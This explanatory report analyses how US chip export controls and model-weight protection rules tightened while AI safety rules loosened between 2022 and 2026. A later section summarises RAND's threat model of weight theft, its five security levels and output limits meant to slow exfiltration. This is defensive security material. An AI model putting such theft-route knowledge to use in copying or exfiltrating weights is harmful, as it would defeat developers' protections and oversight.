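# Why AI security rules have tightened while AI safety rules have loosened

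## What counts as a security rule, and what as a safety rule?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to keep the technology out of the hands of foreign rivals, spies and criminals, and to protect the public from harm that AI systems do in everyday use. Competition between states affects both kinds of regulation. Since 2022 the US government has aimed to restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors and AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025).

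In 2025 the same government began to remove safety rules. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, one of President Trump's first acts in office was to rescind President Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies. Vice President Vance then told a summit in Paris that he had not come "to talk about AI safety", but also promised to "safeguard American AI and chip technologies from theft and misuse". The law firm Steptoe, which quoted both remarks, expected national security rules on AI to grow stricter even as the administration dropped many of Biden's other measures.

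Governments have tightened AI security rules while loosening AI safety rules, which is hard to explain if rivalry simply lowers standards. Every licence and test takes time and money, so a government in a hurry to beat a competitor should want fewer of all of them.

People commonly describe AI competition as either a race to the bottom or an arms race. In a race to the bottom, governments lower their standards one after another to avoid losing business or advantage to each other. Protection becomes weaker everywhere, and the government that moved first gains no lasting benefit. In an arms race, rival states build up military capability in response to each other. In an AI arms race, states treat chips, models and data centres as sources of military power to amass at home and deny to their rivals.

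Neither a race to the bottom nor an arms race easily explains why security rules have tightened while safety rules have loosened. A race to the bottom would explain looser consumer rules but not stricter chip licences. An arms race would explain the licences and perhaps some haste over testing. Defense Secretary Hegseth, for example, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But an arms race less easily explains why a government would relax its rules on hiring software.

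### Hostile outsiders and ordinary use

A security rule is meant to stop hostile outsiders from obtaining, stealing or using AI technology. A safety rule is meant to protect users and the public from harm caused by an AI system or its ordinary use. Consumer protection rules count as safety rules.

The distinction between safety and security is older than AI. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the nuclear industry, where governments negotiated separately over safety (preventing accidents) and security (stopping people who mean harm), and law and information-sharing then developed separately too. For AI, the paper defines safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the outside world, and security as protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders.

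Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, divide the field by intent instead. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may garble it, and they can detect the error with a checksum, a short number that Alice computes from the text and Bob computes again. But Eve can alter the message on purpose and compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to guard against her. Guarding against noise is safety and guarding against Eve is security, and they need different tools because noise does not adapt to the defence.

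Both papers are about engineering, and both definitions are too narrow for public policy. A licence requirement for selling chips to China, for example, protects no particular AI system from attack, since the buyer wants to pay for the hardware. It is still a security rule because the government regards the buyer as a hostile outsider and wants to keep the technology from it. This report's definition therefore includes "obtaining" and "using" as well as "stealing".

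Misuse is hard to classify. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety matter, but they put deliberate exploitation of a system under security. By the test of the hostile outsider, a rule to stop a foreign intelligence service from turning a model on a power grid is a security rule, while a rule about false medical advice that a chatbot gives to an ordinary patient is a safety rule. Qi and colleagues also mention casual users who feed a model hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. A rule aimed at people like them could count as either, so it would be a mistake to let much depend on how anyone classifies it.

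### Four questions, three rules

Four questions are enough to place most rules:

1. Whom does the rule protect?
2. Against what?
3. Who bears the cost?
4. Does it bind?

Whether a rule counts as security or safety depends on what it protects and what threat it addresses. Cost and legal force don't affect the classification, but they matter for explaining why rules have tightened or loosened. A government may find it easier to impose a rule when foreigners pay for it, and a voluntary rule is weak evidence that a government has tightened anything.

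A chip licence is the easiest case. It is an export control, a legal requirement for a government licence before goods, software or technology pass to a foreign country or person. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Its chip rule of November 2026 deals with rented computing power, since a Chinese company that cannot import advanced US chips may still use them remotely in a third country's data centre. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of computing power.

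The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is purely a security rule. Its stated purpose is to prevent "certain foreign actors" from using US-based computing power to threaten national security and foreign policy interests. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for customers of online shops and social networks, because they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption does not depend on whether these systems harm their users.

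The rule burdens several parties. Chinese companies lose access to computing power. Foreign data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and those that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Sellers, including American ones, must keep records of those investigations and may lose business. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but buyers headquartered in the US are exempt as long as someone files monthly reports on the shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule became binding on 19 November 2026, while BIS was still inviting comments on it.

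Pre-deployment testing can be a safety or a security measure, depending on what the examiners are looking for. It means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release, and Lin and colleagues give it as an example of a safety measure. But the testing can also focus on security. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for government review of certain frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a review of up to 30 days that concentrates on advanced cyber capabilities and other national security concerns. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the order gives the US government access to a model before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models qualify.

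So the review mainly protects the government and the operators of critical infrastructure from attackers who use the model to break into their systems. That makes it a security measure, whereas a test of whether the same model misleads patients or acts against its user's instructions would be a safety measure, even if the same staff ran it. Unlike the chip licence, the review burdens domestic developers, who may have to wait a month to sell their product.

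Sources disagree about whether the review is binding. Formally it is not, because the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the administration could not have imposed a permit system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the courts would quickly block an attempt. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". HSF Kramer relays reports that lend this view some support: the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, beginning with a smaller group of users.

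Both claims may well be right, since one is about what a court would enforce and the other is about what a company dares to refuse. Outsiders are poorly placed to settle the question because the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it private. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers. For now, the fairest entry is "not binding in law, possibly binding in practice".

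A law that requires developers to protect model weights from theft is both a security rule and a safety rule. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer. The law is a security rule because Lin and colleagues list weights among the assets that an adversary may try to steal. It is also a safety rule because a thief who runs the model on his own machines can remove the filters and monitoring that protected the public. Qi and colleagues make the general point that security is often a precondition of safety. The law therefore protects the developer and the state from a rival, and the public from an unsupervised copy, at the developer's expense.

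The same overlap appears in a rule US officials announced in January 2025, which placed export controls on certain closed weights, meaning weights the developer has not published (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who accepted "safety and security mitigations".

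A rule that could count as either security or safety cannot help show that the two kinds of rules have moved in opposite directions. Counting it only as security would make the tightening look larger, and counting it only as safety would make the loosening look smaller. It makes sense to count it as both and base the comparison on other rules.

### Building blocks and applications

In *Don't Be Fooled*, an opinion article published in the Guardian in October 2025, Alanoca and Lévesque offer a different way to see the American mixture, based on which layers of AI technology the government regulates. Chips and data centres are at the bottom, models are above them, and applications such as chatbots and image generators are on top. Washington, they argue, leaves the applications alone while it regulates the building blocks, a policy they summarise as "light touch at the surface, iron grip at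 the core". Both Biden and Trump intervened in the chip trade, Biden by restricting sales to China and Trump by negotiating deals with countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

Alanoca and Lévesque describe three waves of rules. The first, above all the European Union's AI Act, dealt with visible uses of AI in health, employment and policing, out of concern about discrimination and surveillance. American and Chinese rules then covered AI's building blocks, out of concern about military advantage and malicious use. Alanoca and Lévesque see a third wave beginning that combines both sets of concerns, and they think this approach works better. They also complain that officials hide the American controls in dense administrative language, so the public hears only free-market rhetoric.

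The opposing view is that talk of a race with China leads to plain deregulation, according to Homeland Security News Wire, or to what the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice".

Alanoca and Lévesque are right that "deregulation" is a poor word for a government that licenses chips, and the rule of November 2026, a year after their article, supports their point. But a government can also intervene in ways that loosen control over AI's building blocks, as a deal to send chips to the Emirates may well do. Nor can we tell whom a rule protects from the layer it regulates. By Alanoca and Lévesque's own account, China restricts models, which are a building block, to combat deepfakes, and that is at least partly for the public's sake.

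*What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, finds that five of the seven parts of a White House legislative framework call for new federal action, on child safety and AI-enabled fraud among other things. The administration wants to keep the development of frontier AI itself free of regulation. This would nearly reverse the pattern of light rules for AI's applications and strict rules for frontier development, but the framework is a request to Congress, not a law.

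### Exceptions on both sides

That security rules have tightened while safety rules have loosened is therefore a claim to test. Both halves of it have exceptions.

In January 2026 the US government published conditions for licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The cap limits these sales but still allows them. For much of the following year, the administration delayed, dropped or softened measures that might antagonise Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington's China Hawks*. Even after the November rule, Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note, *Recursive Self-Denial*, considers a middle course between deal-making and strict enforcement the most likely path for US controls.

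The US has no comprehensive federal AI law, but it still has safety rules, and much of the lawmaking on them happens in the states. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills across 46 state legislatures by July 2026. Most bills never become law, but the paper also lists enacted rules on risky AI systems in Colorado, California, New York and Texas, and others on chatbots and hiring.

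Some apparent changes do not alter any binding rule. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Dropping the word "safety" may well reflect the administration's priorities, but the new name by itself does not change any developer's duties. Likewise, BIS now uses the phrase "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, but the phrase does not make any chip harder to export.

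Even a published regulation may go unenforced. The January 2025 controls on weights were part of a larger export regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which The Regulatory Review presented as a turning point in how the United States regulates AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in November 2026 in the same document that tightened the controls on chips. A count of published rules would show a great tightening in early 2025 and a partial loosening in late 2026, although BIS says it never enforced the rule. Voluntary pledges also need care, because a company can withdraw a pledge but breaks the law if it ships a controlled chip without a licence.

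## Have export controls on AI chips really tightened?

Chip controls are the main evidence that rivalry has tightened security rules. Between October 2022 and January 2025, BIS issued four rounds of controls, each broader than the last. Since then it has abandoned its most ambitious rule and let Chinese companies buy chips that it used to block. In November 2026 it extended its controls to cover renting out chips as well as shipping them.

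### Four rounds of tightening

The first round came on 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted exports to China and Macau of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS used "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US law to goods that foreign factories make with US technology. It also limited what Americans could do with such items anywhere in the world, even when no US product was involved.

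BIS widened these controls in October 2023. The 2022 rule had judged chips partly by interconnect speed, or how fast they exchange data with each other, so a designer could bring a chip under the limit by slowing its connections but not its arithmetic. BIS replaced this test with one based on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been getting restricted goods through other countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

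In December 2024 BIS added 140 names to its Entity List, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). US companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to anyone on the list, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. In the same package, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring a licence to export the most advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited quantities. BIS would normally refuse exports to Macau and 23 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country had an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which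 its government could as much as double by making security commitments to Washington.

TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for the fact that chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800. A country's allocation was therefore equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. There was also an exception for small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives its limit as 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

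The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, so the worldwide licensing system never operated. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Three reversals

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to satisfy US limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted it anyway, without a grace period for pending orders. The chip had no other buyers, and Nvidia wrote down its H20 inventory by $4.5 billion, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025).

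The administration changed its mind in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product, according to Sims in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*. Commerce kept the licence requirement but agreed to grant licences. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in turn agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from Nvidia's AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

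The H200 was a larger concession. Tom's Hardware estimates in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it delivers roughly six times the performance of the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, that approved Chinese customers could buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change official on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse licenses for such chips to China, but would now decide case by case.

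The government collects 25% of the H200 revenue as an import duty. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the chips travel from the manufacturer, TSMC, to the United States for inspection, where the government takes the duty, and then go on to China. Besides the cap on volume, the rules set conditions to protect supplies for American customers and require the Chinese buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register.

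Nvidia's H20 and H200, both Hopper-generation chips, are still eligible for sale to vetted Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. But on 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China.

The third reversal concerns ownership. Companies on the Entity List had been able to buy through subsidiaries that were not on it. In September 2025 BIS issued what exporters call the affiliates rule, which applies the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out that stakes are combined, so the rule would also cover a company in which two listed firms hold 30% and 20%.

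On 10 November 2025, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on its rare earth mineral exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, and the two governments have extended the truce to the same day. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule will then take effect again unless BIS acts.

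In July 2026 the administration also made it easier to export Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

### How many H200s did China get?

The Commerce Department had not approved any H200 sales to China by late February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November that Commerce had licensed nearly 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including H200s and AMD's equivalent. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon lists both as alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

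Far fewer H200s have reached mainland China than Washington licensed. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress of "minimal exports" of the chips, AsiaOne reported. ByteDance and Tencent then received roughly 10,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware, and a handful of other companies expected similar numbers. That suggests mainland China has received tens of thousands of H200s, at most a few percent of the number licensed.

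Many more H200s may be waiting in Hong Kong. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 were there, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law these chips have already reached China, even though mainland companies cannot install them at home.

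Nvidia's reported sales give some reason to doubt the figure of 600,000, however. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that money had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another quarter, but Kessler's testimony makes large deliveries before mid-July unlikely. Neither Nvidia nor Commerce has published a count that would settle the matter.

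China, rather than the American conditions, largely kept the number of H200 deliveries down. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had mostly refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The low number of deliveries is therefore not evidence that US controls are strict.

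### Renting instead of buying

The rentals that the November 2026 rule targets grew out of a gap in the earlier controls. In October 2023 BIS prohibited unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not expressly mention rented computing power. Renting therefore appeared to be legal, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

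The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, depends on who will use a data centre's computing power. Suppose a supplier is about to ship 5,000 H100s to a data centre in Germany that plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary.

1. **The customer.** The control covers companies with headquarters in Macau or in any of 24 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It looks at the ultimate parent, so the subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.
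2. **The amount.** The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. At about 15,800 per chip, that is roughly 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives. The 1,000 chips score about 15.8 million, which is over the limit. Splitting them between two sites does not help if the sites share their workloads, because the rule counts linked data centres together.
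3. **The supplier's knowledge.** The supplier needs a licence if it knows about the planned rental, and it cannot avoid this by not asking. If the data centre will not share its checks on who owns its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.
4. **Later changes.** If the data centre has no Chinese customers when the chips arrive but takes on this one a year later, it must get authorisation at that point, even if it bought the chips from someone other than the original importer.

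Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer outside the restricted countries who trains models for a company inside them, which closes an obvious way round the first step. But renting 700 chips instead of 1,000 would stay below the threshold. An older control may still apply if the Chinese company uses more than half of the data centre's capacity, but the company in this example does not.

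BIS may license rentals above the threshold and will decide case by case, whereas it still presumes it will refuse most direct sales to China. The H200 is an exception to that presumption, which makes the rules rather strange. Chinese companies hold US licences to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, according to Tom's Hardware, but a foreign data centre now needs a licence to rent those companies more than about 750 chips of the same computing power.

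The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because the US government sees a high risk that someone will divert chips from these countries to China. When BIS considers an application, it looks at the country's export controls and its cooperation with US enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt, so two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia may face different requirements for the same chips, depending on where their owners are based.

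The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their own chips made abroad. In January 2025 BIS told factories to presume that certain advanced chips were meant for data centres, and so needed a licence, unless they could show otherwise. The new rule removes two of the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is from China, one of the five newly added countries or certain other countries. In most of these cases the designer must now have US approval.

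The repeal of the Diffusion Rule removed its three country groups, its exceptions for allies and small orders, its special programme for approved data centres, and its control on model weights. Chip exports remained restricted, because BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and restored the earlier licence requirements for the countries covered since 2023.

BIS says that large rentals of computing capacity to Chinese companies were already illegal under the rule of October 2023, but its earlier advice makes this hard to accept. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice, which stated that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and it would not have needed the bill if it already had that authority.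 Data centre operators that relied on the earlier advice now have to decide whether to report themselves.

The rule affected business within days. Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, and the Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. Kress replied that demand from other customers would make up for the loss, The Vanguard USA reported. China has threatened countermeasures.

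### Megaspeed

Enforcement has been much slower than rulemaking. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

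By then, political pressure to act was strong. News had broken of Huang's past relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had still not listed the company. BIS then listed Megaspeed and six linked companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba denies that the subsidiary ever diverted chips, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

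Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, argues that Megaspeed's listing has no effect because BIS did not apply a foreign direct product rule to the company. Nvidia's chips are made abroad, so Megaspeed could keep buying them unless another US rule restricted the sales, as HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) explains. The November rule does seem to restrict them, since it requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. McGuire's point still matters because BIS reviews those licence applications case by case, whereas it refuses listed companies by default.

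These were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters had reported in June 2026 that Commerce was holding off on listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as national security risks. Commerce wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

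Meanwhile, restricted chips kept reaching China. According to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*, Huang acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with restricted Nvidia chips into the country, but maintained that Nvidia had never sold to anyone it expected to divert the chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese models' published weights which suggest the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, but the patterns cannot show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

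### Upward, uneven or a bargaining tool?

All three descriptions have some support, but they rest on different measures.

The scope of the rules suggests that they have tightened. In 2022 the controls applied mainly to exports to China and Macau. By the end of 2026, even without the Diffusion Rule, they covered dozens of countries and any data centre in the world that rents enough computing power to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term expansion, though it has come "in fits and starts".

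The rules on which chips Chinese companies may buy have changed less consistently. The companies lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and regained it that summer. Since January 2026 they have been able to buy the much more powerful H200. The US also added to the Entity List unevenly, with 140 additions in a single day in December 2024 and none for more than a year from October 2025.

The timing and terms of the reversals are the best evidence that controls have become a bargaining tool. BIS suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for a Chinese concession on minerals and tied the suspension to the length of the truce. The government also takes a share of the revenue from chips it had previously withheld on security grounds. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Kessler that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". According to Financial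 Express, Kessler defended the H200 decision by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

Bargaining explains the reversals better than it explains the November 2026 rule. That rule took effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi, and no known Chinese concession could reverse it. It may have resulted more from a dispute inside the government. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this unusual statement as evidence of a split between agencies.

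Export controls on AI chips have tightened since 2022, but unevenly since 2025, and the president can still relax several of them in negotiations. Congress is considering bills that would limit this power. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block licences to export advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

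## What protection is demanded for model weights and research?

A company that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model can try to steal someone else's. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of this risk by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with a copy of the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights, and must pay for computing power to run the model. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

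Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

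| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access, software that hinders copying |
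| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The limits on output work because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an ordinary answer to a user takes up very little. If the hardware caps a server's output at one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice the theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on a model's output that are meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

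RAND's experts largely agreed on what the two lowest levels require, but not on the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which would slow research. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

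RAND offered the levels as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance regime. Others have since tried to turn the highest level into detailed requirements in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels for the techniques that improve AI systems. These techniques are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation.

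### What level do developers reach?

Developers keep the details of their defences private, so outsiders have to judge them mostly by their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes ASL-3, the security standard that Anthropic set for its more dangerous models. The standard requires protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but against state-sponsored hackers only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. That is close to SL3 and short of SL4. Anthropic wrote that it expected to need a higher standard that protects against states, especially if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

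Anthropic weakened the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, about a week before announcing that the standard was in effect. The revised policy excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Among employees, it still covered only those without access to the systems that process the weights, which left out the people who could do the most damage. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with serious cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google made some of these recommendations depend on other developers adopting similar protection.

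80,000 Hours, an organisation that publishes research and interviews on AI risk, considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. It cites no confirmed theft, but that is only mildly reassuring because RAND found that most advanced attackers go undetected for years. Developers' security promises suggest that the better-protected companies aim to stop criminals and ordinary spies, but don't show that any of them could keep out a determined state.

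### What the law requires of developers

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a general federal control on weights. It required a licence to export closed weights if the developer had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model, which would take 10,000 H100 chips about two months at their theoretical top speed. It exempted many transfers to companies based in the United States and allied countries. The rule would have burdened developers that wanted to run their best models in foreign data centres, but BIS never enforced it. It mainly governed where developers could send their weights, and would have done less to make a developer in California protect its own servers.

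Congress has been more direct, but only with defence contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, including the weights. The Pentagon must then add the framework to its procurement rules, which will bind companies that develop or host AI for the military. The most capable systems will face requirements similar to those for national security systems. The rule could become strict and expensive, and Crowell & Moring expects it to influence security standards outside defence. But the act does not set standards outside defence, so a developer without Pentagon business can ignore the framework.

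The next defence act was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. The House passed its version in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with a Senate committee's draft. The House bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but only within the Defense Department.

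President Trump has also made protecting models an official aim. In June 2026 he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect frontier models from foreign theft, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports. Under the memorandum, vendors need the government's approval to disable a system that the military depends on. Slaughter and May note that Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models, also lists protecting American intellectual property among its aims.

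Binding duties on developers come mainly from California and the EU. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of security. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. This requirement applies to American companies that sell such models in Europe. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026, though what counts as "adequate" is open to dispute.

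American law punishes people who steal AI trade secrets. In 2024, for example, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such prosecutions may deter employees in California, but they are much less likely to deter hackers in a foreign intelligence service.

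### Distillation

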